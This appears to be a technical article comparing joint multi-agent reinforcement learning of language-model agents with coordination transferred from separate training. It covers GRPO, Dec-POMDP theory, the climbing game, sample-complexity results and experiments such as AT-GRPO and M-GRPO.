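# Training AI Agents Together, Compared with Coordination That Transfers from Other Training

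## The two routes to coordination and how to compare them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task or on linked parts of it. Most such systems now run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to write text, code and commands. Developers have two ways of getting these agents to work well together. In explicit multi-agent training, they put several agents into the same training tasks and reward at least one of them for how well the group does. In joint training, the strictest form of this, every agent in the group learns. Developers can instead rely on incidental transfer, where they train each model without rewarding it for group performance and count on its general skills, such as following instructions and keeping track of a plan, to carry over when it meets other agents.

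It is hard to tell which route gives stronger coordination, mainly because a team of agents usually differs from a lone agent in several ways besides its training.

### Agents, orchestrators, sub-agents and peers

Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows. A workflow calls the model at each of the steps a programmer fixed in advance. In an agent, the model chooses the next step and the tool for it, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, then checks the result and continues until the task ends or it reaches a limit.

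An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. This suits jobs whose parts can't be listed beforehand, such as a change to a program that may affect two files or twenty. A sub-agent is an agent that the orchestrator starts for one part of the job. The orchestrator uses it much like a tool. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator can act for itself, delegate or finish, and it delegates through a tool call. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), that call contains a subgoal, a selection of context, a set of tools and a budget. The sub-agent works within these until it submits a result, and then it terminates.

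Peer agents work together with no fixed hierarchy. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, offers something close to this with agent teams, in addition to ordinary sub-agents. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a sub-agent returns its result to the caller, while team members message each other directly and claim jobs from a shared list, with a file lock to stop two of them from claiming the same job at once. The distinction isn't sharp in practice, because a lead session still starts the team and writes the list, and sub-agents that Claude has named can also message each other.

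### What coordination consists of

In *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), Malone and Crowston gave the standard definition of coordination, "managing dependencies between activities", and concluded that independent activities need no coordination. They matched common dependencies with common ways of handling them, and their scheme fits LLM agents fairly well. Dividing work means breaking a goal into subtasks and assigning each one. Sharing information matters when one agent's output is another's input, because it has to arrive on time and in a usable form. Agents can interfere with each other when they share resources, so two agents that edit the same file need something like turn-taking or a priority order. When agents reach incompatible results or want incompatible things, they need a way to settle the conflict, such as a manager's decision, a vote or a test.

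By this standard, some well-known multi-agent products hardly coordinate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that the instances inside xAI's Grok 4 Heavy all solve the same task, and that the agents in Anthropic's Claude Research take different subtasks but change nothing in a shared environment. Instances of Claude Code do edit the same codebase and can interfere with each other's work. A test needs dependencies like these to show whether coordination training helped.

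Malone and Crowston also wrote that incentives matter less in computer systems than among people, because a programmer usually controls a module's incentives completely. Developers have less direct control over LLM agents. They choose a reward, and the agents form habits through training on it.

### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. For each prompt, the model writes several attempts. A checker scores each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on a program. The training software then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. For an agent, an attempt may be a long string of tool calls and messages rather than a single answer.

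Most of the multi-agent experiments on LLMs discussed below build on one version of this loop, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used it to train a reasoning model on a large scale. For one question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$, the number that decides how strongly training pushes towards it or away from it, is

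$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two correct attempts therefore get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and the two wrong ones get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage, so training makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. Two further terms keep the model from moving too far in one step or too far from where it began.

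*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of about 0.58 and advantages of about ±0.87. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, because it can be zero.

If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an evenly split group produces the largest update. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group have the same result with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick put the share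 of such groups at 44 per cent for groups of eight, across about 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates.

By the same formula, a lone agent that solves 5 per cent of its tasks will have all four attempts in a group succeed or all four fail about 81 per cent of the time, compared with only 12.5 per cent for a team that solves half of its tasks. The team then learns faster from the same number of attempts because it starts out better, whether or not it learns anything about working together.

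Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division gives extra weight to questions where most attempts get the same result, and that dropping it gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct attempts among many failures, which may be the ones worth learning from. Without the division, the advantages in the example are +0.5 and −0.5.

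### A ladder of training arrangements

There are several arrangements between training one model alone and training a group as a team. They differ in which models' weights change and in what the score depends on.

| Arrangement | Whose weights change | What the score depends on | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | That agent's | Its own result | Incidental transfer |
| Orchestrator with frozen sub-agents | The orchestrator's | The result of the whole group | Explicit, but not joint |
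| Sub-agents with local scores | Each sub-agent's | Its own part of the work | Incidental transfer |
| All agents with a team reward | Every agent's | The joint result | Explicit and joint |
| Varied or competing partners | One agent's or several agents' | The joint result, or victory over an opponent | Explicit if the agent earns a joint reward |

*E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator. Its sub-agents are frozen, meaning their weights stay fixed, and are treated as part of the environment. The orchestrator earns reward for task performance and for complete, workable plans, with a deduction for the resources used to carry them out. Mathematically, this is single-agent reinforcement learning with unusually capable tools. It still counts as explicit multi-agent training because the reward depends on how well the orchestrator and its sub-agents perform together. What the orchestrator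 learns may not help much, though. In *MAS-Orchestra* (2026), a trained orchestrator started more sub-agents as tasks grew more complex and largely matched their arrangement to the structure of the task, but this did not always produce better results than a single agent.

For local scores and team rewards, the coding team of Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, is a good example. One agent writes a program and another writes tests for it. The coder's local score is the share of trusted tests that its program passes. The tester's is the pass rate of a program known to be correct on the tests that it wrote. The team reward, which both receive, is the pass rate of the finished program. Each agent's total is

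$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{t,i}^{\text{loc}}$$

where $t$ is the turn, $i$ the agent and $\alpha$ the weight on the team's result, which the experiments set to 1. With $\alpha$ at zero, the same two agents could go on exchanging drafts through the whole of training without either earning anything from the other's success.

In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) train agents only on their joint result. In one task, two small models summarise the same Reddit post, one briefly and one at length. The reward depends on the ratio of the two lengths, the overlap in vocabulary and the use of linking words, so neither model can secure it alone. Both receive the same advantage, which is the joint return minus the group's mean, with no division by the standard deviation. Because the advantage is shared, it doesn't show which agent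 earned the reward. This credit assignment problem has prompted several changes to the method.

The last arrangement changes the partner between episodes, so an agent cannot rely on one teammate's habits. Competition is harder to classify, because two copies of a model playing a zero-sum game against each other share a task, but neither gains from a good joint result. Any cooperation the model shows afterwards is incidental transfer, even though it never trained alone.

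"Sub-agent training" can therefore mean either route. Suppose a developer trains a search helper to work under an orchestrator. If the helper is scored on finding the right document, it practises a solo skill, and any benefit to a team is incidental. If it is scored on whether the orchestrator's final answer is right, the developer is rewarding joint behaviour, and a helper that finds the document but reports it confusingly will score worse. The hierarchy and the task are the same in both cases. Some systems change arrangement during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as trained first with frozen sub-agents and then jointly. The label also depends on the skill. An orchestrator that has practised only delegation has not been rewarded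 for working with equals, so if it turns out to be a good peer, that is also transfer.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

An experiment to test whether training agents together helps should change only the training arrangement. Both groups of agents should start from the same base model, since a stronger model will usually do better however it was trained. They should also have the same training tasks, test tasks, amount of training computation, and token limit at test.

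Zhao and colleagues get closer to this than most. They start every variant from the same base model, one of two sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 (1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters), and run it alone or as a team, with training and without. These are some of their success rates, in per cent:

| Task and model size | Lone agent, untrained | Lone agent, trained | Team, untrained | Team, trained together (shared weights) |
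|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 1.7B | 7 | 29 | 69 | 99 |
| Route planning on a grid, 1.7B | 5 | 11 | 10 | 96 |
| Route planning on a grid, 8B | 12 | 47 | 71 | 93 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 8B | 9 | 14 | 16 | 96 |

On Sudoku, the trained team beats the untrained lone agent by 92 points, but an untrained team, made of one frozen model with two sets of instructions, already had 62 of those points. The larger model's result on route planning looks similar. In Sokoban, and for the smaller model on route planning, forming a team added little and almost all the gain came with training. Comparing only a trained team with a lone agent would not distinguish these cases.

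A team can beat a lone agent for several reasons unrelated to joint training. It may have better tools, as in the mathematics tasks of Zhao and colleagues, where one team member could run code while the lone agent could only reason. The team also gets more turns, although that seems to have mattered less, because letting a lone agent revise its work repeatedly in coding and mathematics did not improve its results. Training compute is harder to equalise. Both settings used four sampled candidates and at most four turns, but the algorithm draws four candidates per agent per turn, so a team of two writes roughly twice as many responses per turn in training.

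The systems being compared often differ most in how many tokens they use at test time. Anthropic's multi-agent research system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal evaluation, but Epoch AI notes that it used 3.75 times as many tokens. It coordinated its agents largely through detailed prompts that fixed their roles and number. In August 2026 Anthropic also compared two ways of searching for security flaws in software: a swarm, which is a large group of agents that share information as they work, and agents that searched independently. The swarm ran for a long time, and the independent agents were told to look only in a limited set of places, so the raw totals are weak evidence about coordination. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that, adjusted for tokens, the two found similar numbers of flaws.

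Comparing a trained team with an untrained team controls for the extra tokens and tools, but it doesn't show that joint training was needed, because almost any relevant training might have helped. Liu and colleagues' writing experiments have this weakness. After joint training, their two summarisers reached 94.5 per cent of the maximum reward, against 36.7 per cent for a single model and between 21 and 24 per cent for three kinds of untrained team. But the single model and the untrained teams were only prompted, and the reward measured such things as length ratios and linking words. A model trained alone on those features might have closed much of the gap.

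The relevant comparison is between teams of agents that trained together and teams of agents that trained apart. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison on route planning with the smaller model. Two specialists trained separately reached 16 per cent when combined, while two trained in the team reached 96 per cent. The gap is probably too large for differences in compute to explain all of it. However, the separately trained agents had never seen a prompt containing a partner's messages, so some of their failure may come from the unfamiliar format rather than a lack of cooperative skill. A stricter control would keep both agents in the team throughout training and reward each one only for its own part of the task.

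## What theory predicts about joint and separate training

How much agents gain from training together should depend on how much each agent's best action depends on what the others do. Theorists make this precise with a model of team decisions called the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). In this model, each agent sees only part of the situation and chooses its own actions, but all agents receive the same reward.

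### The formal model of a team

Liu and colleagues use this model for their teams of language models. It has the following parts:

- $n$ agents;
- a state $s_t$, which is everything relevant at turn $t$;
- an observation $o_{i,t}$ for each agent $i$, which is the prompt it receives;
- an action $a_{i,t}$ for each agent, which is its whole reply;
- a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions;
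- a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$, one number for the joint action $a_t = (a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t})$;
- a limit of $H$ turns.

Each agent has a policy $\pi_i$, which chooses its next action from its own past observations and actions. The team's problem is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^* = (\pi_1^*, \dots, \pi_n^*) = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

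For a coding team, the state includes the files, the test results and what the user wants. One agent might see a failing test while another sees the function that causes the failure. In Liu and colleagues' formal model, the reward can't depend on what the user wants, so a team can maximise its reward and still disappoint the user.

The problem is hard because each agent's policy can use only that agent's own history. A single agent that saw every observation could reproduce anything the team did, so with perfect learning it would never do worse than the team.

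Because the agents share a reward, the best joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves this by showing that if one agent could gain by changing, the whole team would gain, so the policy wasn't the best one. But an equilibrium isn't necessarily the best joint policy. Suppose two agents receive a reward of 0 if both choose action 0, a positive reward $K$ if both choose action 1, and $-P$ if they differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone lowers the team's reward to $-P$. A bad convention can therefore persist even when the agents' interests don't conflict.

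### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, a small game in which learners tend to end up with such a convention. Two agents each choose a, b or c at the same time, and both receive the number in the table for their pair of choices.

| Row agent's choice | Column agent plays a | Column agent plays b | Column agent plays c |
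|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the row agent trains separately, against a partner that picks each action a third of the time. Its average rewards are

$$a: \tfrac{11-30+0}{3} \approx -6.33 \qquad b: \tfrac{-30+7+6}{3} \approx -5.67 \qquad c: \tfrac{0+0+5}{3} \approx 1.67$$

so it learns to play c. A column agent that trains the same way gets averages of about −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, and it learns c too. Put together, the two earn 5 where 11 was possible. Neither has learned badly, since c really is the best reply to a random partner.

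Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this problem relative overgeneralisation. Agents prefer a worse equilibrium because their own action in it earns more when averaged over everything the partner could do. They point out that this needs at least three actions per agent. In the two-action game above, the average favours the better pair, because against a partner that chooses between its actions with equal probability, action 1 earns $(K-P)/2$ on average and action 0 earns only $-P/2$.

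Training the two agents together doesn't reliably solve the problem. Both explore at random early on, so each faces something close to the random partner, and the −30 penalties make action a look terrible. In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, both learners first settled on c, for a reward of 5. This pair isn't an equilibrium, because the row agent can earn 6 by switching to b while its partner stays on c. The row agent made that switch, the column agent followed it to b, and the pair stayed at 7. To reach 11, both would have to move to a at once, because if only one moves, the reward drops from 7 to −30. Even moving from 5 to 7 can take a long time if exploration fades too early.

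Letting the agents see each other's actions hardly helps. Claus and Boutilier compared learners that ignore their partner with learners that see the partner's actions and estimate the reward for each pair of actions separately. The second kind can discover that they get a reward of 11 when both play a. But to choose an action, they average these estimates, weighted by how often the partner has played each action, and the results are almost the same as for learners that ignore their partner. Both versions are joint training, since both agents learn from a shared reward.

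Neural networks have had the same problem. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), a method that trained each agent independently scored 175 on the climbing game. Its counterpart with a centralised critic, an extra network that uses information from all the agents during training, got the same score. That is 7 per step if an episode lasts 25 steps, as the benchmark's other scores imply.

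GRPO is vulnerable too, because it also compares actions with an average. The mean reward over all nine action pairs in the climbing game is about −3.44. If both agents begin at random and the advantage is the joint reward minus the mean of a large group, the row agent's expected advantages are −2.89 for a, −2.22 for b and +5.11 for c, so the first updates push it towards c. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) proves a related result for policy gradient methods, which include GRPO. In its two-agent example, learners that start close enough to the worse pair of policies move towards it.

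One remedy is to make learners optimistic, so that each judges an action mainly by the best reward it has earned, on the assumption that its partner will eventually learn to match it. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, tuned several methods and ran each 500 times. Ordinary independent learners found the reward of 11 in 16 per cent of runs, while three kinds of optimistic learner found it every time. Optimism works less well when rewards are noisy, because a high reward may only be luck. When some of the rewards were random, the most optimistic method succeeded in 7 per cent of runs, while a version that adjusts its optimism to the noise succeeded in all of them. When every reward was random, that version succeeded in 58 per cent of runs. Wei and Luke's lenient learners start out optimistic and gradually give more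 weight to averages. Much of the reward for language-model agents is noisy too, so it is unclear how much optimism would help them.

Language models also don't start from random play. If both agents in the climbing game begin by choosing action *a* about two-thirds of the time and split the rest evenly between *b* and *c*, then *a* is already the best reply for both, and training pushes them towards the payoff of 11. A habit from earlier training can therefore determine the outcome of joint training, so joint training and transfer are less separate than they look.

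### Learning while the others learn

To each agent, the other agents are part of the environment, so the environment changes as they learn. This problem is called non-stationarity. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) notes that each update to one agent's policy changes the returns of all the others. In the climbing game, for example, action b is worth 6 to the row agent while its partner plays c, 7 if the partner switches to b, and −30 if the partner tries a. An estimate of b's value that was correct a thousand rounds ago may now be badly wrong.

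Most convergence proofs for single-agent learning assume that an action taken in a given state always has the same odds of each result. This assumption fails when there are several learners. Claus and Boutilier argue that their learners will still almost surely reach an equilibrium if they keep trying every action but explore less and less over time. That equilibrium may not be the best one, and reaching it may take too long to be useful in a complicated game.

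Exploration makes the problem worse as teams grow. If each of $n$ agents tries something unusual with probability $\varepsilon$, Matignon and colleagues calculate that at least one of them does so with probability

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each agent independently explores with probability $\varepsilon$ = 10 per cent, the chance that at least one is exploring at a given step is 19 per cent for two agents and about 96 per cent for thirty. An agent in the larger team therefore rarely sees how well its action works when all its teammates follow their usual policies. If it mistakes a teammate's exploration for a lasting change and adapts to it, it can disrupt the others in turn.

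Training with a frozen partner avoids this because the environment stays fixed, so the usual proofs apply again. But the agent can only learn the best reply to what its partner already does. If the column agent is frozen on c, the row agent will learn b and earn 6, however long it trains. It could earn 7 or 11 only if its partner changed. An orchestrator with frozen sub-agents is less limited, because it can change what they do through its instructions, but it can't teach them to report more clearly or to ask when an instruction makes no sense.

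### How many samples a team needs

Even where a team can learn good coordination, it may need more training data than a single agent. Su and Wu (2026) compare the two mathematically in the ICML paper *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*. In their model, $K$ agents write successive parts of one answer. Each agent has its own trainable weights and sees the prompt and everything written before its turn. Prompts come independently from a fixed distribution, answers have a maximum length, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and a small change in the weights makes only a small change in behaviour. The analysis also assumes that training finds the policy with the best score on its samples, so training cannot get stuck at a local optimum as it can in the climbing game.

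The question is how many samples are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward with high probability. Let $d$ be the effective number of trainable dimensions in the single agent and $d_i$ the number in team member $i$. Leaving out the logarithmic terms, the results are

$$N_{\text{single}} \sim \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad N_{\text{independent}} \sim \frac{\max_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad N_{\text{dependent}} \sim \frac{K^2 \sum_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

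The middle formula applies when the score for each part of a task depends only on that part, and the last applies when it also depends on earlier parts. A team of three agents, each a third of the size of the single agent, needs about a third as many samples as the single agent if the parts are independent, and nine times as many if they are dependent. On this account, a team keeps its advantage on a dependent task only if $K^2 \sum_i d_i / d$ is at most about 1, so three equal agents would each have to be no more than 1/27 of the size of the single agent.

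Developers may also score the parts separately even though they interact. Su and Wu measure the harm by $\alpha$, the largest gap between the sum of the separate scores (suitably averaged) and the true reward. Their guarantee holds only if the target $\varepsilon$ is greater than $2\alpha$. Ignoring logarithms again, the team has the advantage if its largest member's share of the single agent's dimensions is at most $(1 - 2\alpha/\varepsilon)^2$. If $\alpha$ is 0.02 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the limit is 36 per cent.

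There is good reason to doubt the $K^2$ penalty. Together, the agents' policies form one policy with $\sum_i d_i$ dimensions, which meets the conditions of Su and Wu's single-agent theorem. That theorem gives a bound of about $\sum_i d_i / \varepsilon^2$, with no $K^2$ factor, so the three small agents would need about as many samples as the single agent, not nine times as many. All of these formulas are also upper bounds on the samples needed, so a larger bound for the team doesn't prove that the team needs more.

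Su and Wu's experiments agree with the predicted pattern. They used small artificial regression tasks and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. Teams learned faster when the researchers joined separate questions into one task, and a single agent learned faster when they split one solution into thinking and solving. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports a similar division across 180 agent configurations, where multi-agent coordination helped with tasks that agents could do in parallel and hurt with sequential ones. However, it compares system designs, not ways of training.

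The theorem is also limited in this way, because it compares one agent with several and favours several most when the parts of the task are unrelated. Agents on such a task could just as well train separately, each on its own score. The result therefore supports specialisation but leaves open whether agents should train together when their work depends on each other's. The gap that Zhao and colleagues found between specialists trained together and apart suggests that they sometimes should.

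Turn-taking also makes coordination easier than it is in the climbing game. If the column agent could see the row agent's choice before making its own, it would learn to choose *a* whenever the row agent did, and the row agent could then discover that *a* yields 11.

### What copies of one model share

The theoretical case for transfer rests largely on conventions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes two agents that each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. Claus and Boutilier found that pairs of learners in a game like this settled on each symbol about half the time. An agent from one pair would therefore match an agent from another pair only about half the time. Copies of one model share the same habits, so they may match without having trained together.

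Those habits become a problem when agents have to differ. Suppose each copy picks the first symbol with probability $p$, independently of the other. They match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ and differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half. If $p$ is 0.9, they match 82 per cent of the time and differ 18 per cent of the time.

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that forcing all agents to share one set of weights can make the outcome exponentially worse as the team grows. For example, suppose a team of ten earns a reward only if agents 1 to 5 choose 0 and agents 6 to 10 choose 1. If the agents share a policy and can't tell which number they are, the best they can do is each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, which succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts.

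Dividing up work is a milder and more common case. Suppose 30 agents face 30 tasks, and each must pick one without talking to the others. If they all make the same choice, they cover 1 task. If each picks at random, the chance that nobody picks a given task is $(29/30)^{30}$, or about 0.36, and the expected number covered is

$$30\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^{30}\right) \approx 19$$

An agreed division covers all 30 tasks. Copies of a language model would probably make choices somewhere between identical and random, since they sample their replies but have the same preferences. If every copy chose among the same ten tasks with equal probability, together they would cover between nine and ten.

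Joint training wouldn't necessarily fix this. If agents have the same weights and prompt and choose independently, their best possible policy is to pick a task uniformly at random, so training can't raise their average above about 19. They need something to tell them apart. Separate weights would work, as would putting a different number in each agent's prompt and telling it to take the task with that number. A capable model can follow that instruction without any team training. A shared list that lets only one agent claim each task also works. Messages help less if the copies all send the same proposal at the same time.

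### Predictions that experiments can test

If this theory is right, training agents together should have the largest advantage over training them separately when one agent's best action depends heavily on what another does. The advantage should nearly disappear when each part of a task has its own reliable score. Researchers can test this by varying only how much the parts depend on each other.

The outcome of joint training should also depend on where it starts. Runs that begin with poor coordination should often settle on safe but mediocre strategies, even when the agents could do much better. Runs that begin with a model that already cooperates well should get stuck less often. Average scores can hide this difference, so researchers need to report how many separate runs reached the best outcome.

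Untrained copies should do well at tasks that require matching and badly at tasks that require a division of labour. Numbered roles or a shared task list should remove much of the difficulty with dividing labour. If joint training still adds a large gain with these in place, the agents have probably learned more than how to divide the work.

Agents trained together may learn arbitrary conventions. If they do, they should lose part of their advantage with an unfamiliar partner. Agents whose gains come from general skills, such as reporting clearly or checking a teammate's work, should keep more of their advantage.

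## Experiments that train the same models together and apart

Few experiments train the same models both together and apart. The most direct comparison is the route-planning experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Other studies compare a jointly trained team with a single model, an untrained team or a team with one frozen member.

### How AT-GRPO groups samples by agent and turn

Zhao and colleagues first had to adapt GRPO, which compares attempts in a group fairly only if they all answer the same prompt. In a team, the prompts differ after the first turn. Suppose a coder and a tester work on one problem in four separate runs. By the second turn, each coder's prompt contains its own first draft and its partner's tests. If the four coders are compared anyway, one may get a high advantage only because its partner wrote better tests. Comparing only attempts with identical prompts leaves one attempt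 in each group, so its reward equals the group's mean and its advantage is always zero.

Their method, AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO), samples several replies at every step instead of several whole runs. With two agents that take turns, training on one puzzle works like this:

1. The first agent writes four candidate replies to its current prompt.
2. The software scores each candidate on the team reward plus the agent's local reward, and calculates the four advantages within this group alone.
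3. It files the group under that puzzle, agent and turn, as training data for that agent's model.
4. It carries out the candidate with the highest score. The other three stay in the training data but have no effect on the rest of the run.
5. The second agent sees the result in its prompt and writes four candidates of its own, which the software handles in the same way.
6. The agents continue for up to four turns. After the whole batch of puzzles, each model learns from the groups filed for its own agent, or from all the groups if the agents share one model.

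A run of four turns with two agents therefore produces up to eight groups and 32 replies.

Step 4 assumes that the reply with the best score now also gives the team the best chance of eventual success, an assumption Zhao and colleagues state formally. This is plausible for route planning, where the score measures progress towards the goal and whether the next move lies on a shortest path, but it would be a poor assumption for a task in which a good first move looks bad for several turns. The detailed scores weren't essential, since the 8-billion-parameter team's success rate on route planning fell only from 93 to 89 per cent when the researchers rewarded just final success and valid formatting.

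The grouping matters more on some tasks than on others. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a team reached 82 per cent on route planning when trained with ordinary GRPO and 96 per cent with AT-GRPO. In Sokoban, the larger model reached 30 per cent with ordinary GRPO and 96 per cent with AT-GRPO. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, ordinary GRPO lowered the score of the larger model's team from 17.6 to 10.3 per cent.

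### Specialists trained together and apart

The comparison of separate and joint training uses Qwen3-1.7B on Plan-Path, a puzzle in which two agents find a route around obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. One agent writes a program that calculates a route. The other reads the program and its output, checks them against the map and gives the final list of moves. In this comparison, the researchers call these roles the tool agent and the code agent.

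| Training | Tested as | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lone agent | 5 |
| Tool agent trained alone | Lone agent | 11 |
| Code agent trained alone | Lone agent | 14.5 |
| Both agents trained alone | Team | 16 |
| Both agents trained in the team | Team | 96 |
| Both agents trained in the team, then swapped | Team | 6 |

An untrained team solves 10 per cent of these puzzles. Separate training raised that by 6 percentage points, and joint training by 86.

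Extra training is unlikely to explain the difference, since two solo runs with the team's settings would together produce about as many replies. The choice of algorithm explains at most part of it, because the solo agents trained with ordinary GRPO, and a team trained that way still reached 82 per cent. Role specialisation doesn't explain it either, since both the solo agents and the team included specialists, and a single shared model that played both roles also reached 96 per cent.

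The remaining possible causes of the gain are the team reward and the agents' practice with a partner's messages. *Ablation Studies*, a page in the documentation for the researchers' PettingLLMs software, reports results for three reward schemes on the same puzzle. Agents that trained in the team reached 68 per cent when rewarded only for their local scores, 89 per cent with only the team reward, and 96 per cent with a mixture. On these figures, most of the gain came from practising in the team, and the team reward added at most 28 percentage points.

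However, the documentation is not very reliable. It recommends 2,000 training iterations, while the paper used 150 steps, and it gives a different mixture of rewards. Its figures for a team trained with ordinary GRPO are identical to the paper's for a single agent. The local scores also aren't purely local, because most of the planner's score depends on whether its next move lies on a shortest path, which is close to a score for the task itself.

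The role swap reduced success to 6 per cent, below the untrained team's rate. Zhao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the agents had learned distinct, complementary functions. But the result is weak evidence that they had learned to cooperate, since two agents with different solo skills would also fail if they swapped jobs. The shared model's success also means that a team can coordinate well on this task without a separate set of weights for each role.

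The 80-point gap between separate and joint training might be much smaller with a frontier model. Plan-Path can be solved with standard search algorithms. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the tool agent learning to write these, which a frontier model can already do. Even with the 8-billion-parameter model, an untrained team solved 71 per cent of the puzzles, so joint training could add only about 25 points. A stronger model is also less likely to misread its partner. In one Sokoban example, the tool agent worked out a path for the box, but the untrained planner walked that path itself and hit a wall. After training, the planner went behind the box and pushed it.

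Larger models don't always gain less, though. In Sokoban, joint training took the smaller model's team from 0 to 11.5 per cent and the larger model's from 16 to 98 per cent, perhaps because the smaller model succeeded too rarely to learn much. Coding and mathematics may be a better guide to frontier models, because the base models had already been trained extensively in both. The 8-billion-parameter team improved from 28 to 33.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and from 56.5 to 56.6 per cent on OlympiadBench, a mathematics test. It gained about 20 points on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. None of these results includes a team of separately trained agents.

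### Training the sub-agent as well as the orchestrator

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes training only the orchestrator, with the sub-agents frozen, as the cheapest and most common arrangement. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested what a team gains when the sub-agent learns too. Their main agent plans, uses a reasoning tool and sends search jobs to a sub-agent, which can search the web and open pages. Both agents start from the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B, but each has its own weights.

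The team makes eight attempts at each question. For the main agent, the M-GRPO method applies the usual GRPO formula to those attempts. The reward is 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting, and a badly formatted answer gets no reward.

The sub-agent is harder to train in batches because the main agent may call it twice in one attempt and ten times in another. M-GRPO fixes the number of calls at eight per attempt by randomly duplicating calls when there are fewer and dropping some when there are more. The eight attempts then always provide 64 sub-agent records, which the software compares as one group. In an attempt with two calls, each call appears four times on average, so it has about four times the weight of a call in an attempt with eight. The group also mixes search jobs of different difficulty, a kind of comparison that AT-GRPO avoids.

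The sub-agent's reward has three parts: 0.1 for formatting, 0.4 if the main agent's final answer is correct, and up to 0.5 for how well a language model rates the search itself. If the rating runs from 0 to 1, a correctly formatted sub-agent earns 0.6 for an excellent search when the final answer is wrong, and 0.5 for a useless search when the answer is right. Hong and colleagues argue that putting more weight on the final answer would punish good searches for the main agent's mistakes, while putting more weight on the rating would reward searches that don't help the team.

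The two models train on separate servers with 32 graphics processors each. The main agent's server writes its rewards to a shared database. The sub-agent's server reads them, adds the other parts of the reward and updates its model. The servers therefore do not need to exchange gradients, the large sets of numbers that determine how each weight changes.

Training starts with easy questions that teach the answer format and then moves to harder ones. In the comparison team, the sub-agent learns during the first stage and is frozen only for the second. Hong and colleagues tested the teams every 25 steps on three benchmarks:

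- GAIA, which contains practical questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning;
- XBench-DeepSearch, which tests open-ended research;
- WebWalkerQA, which requires agents to find information by navigating websites.

The team in which both agents kept learning stayed ahead on all three throughout the second stage. The researchers published these results as curves without a table of scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. Each point averages three test runs, but the lead could still come from a lucky training run.

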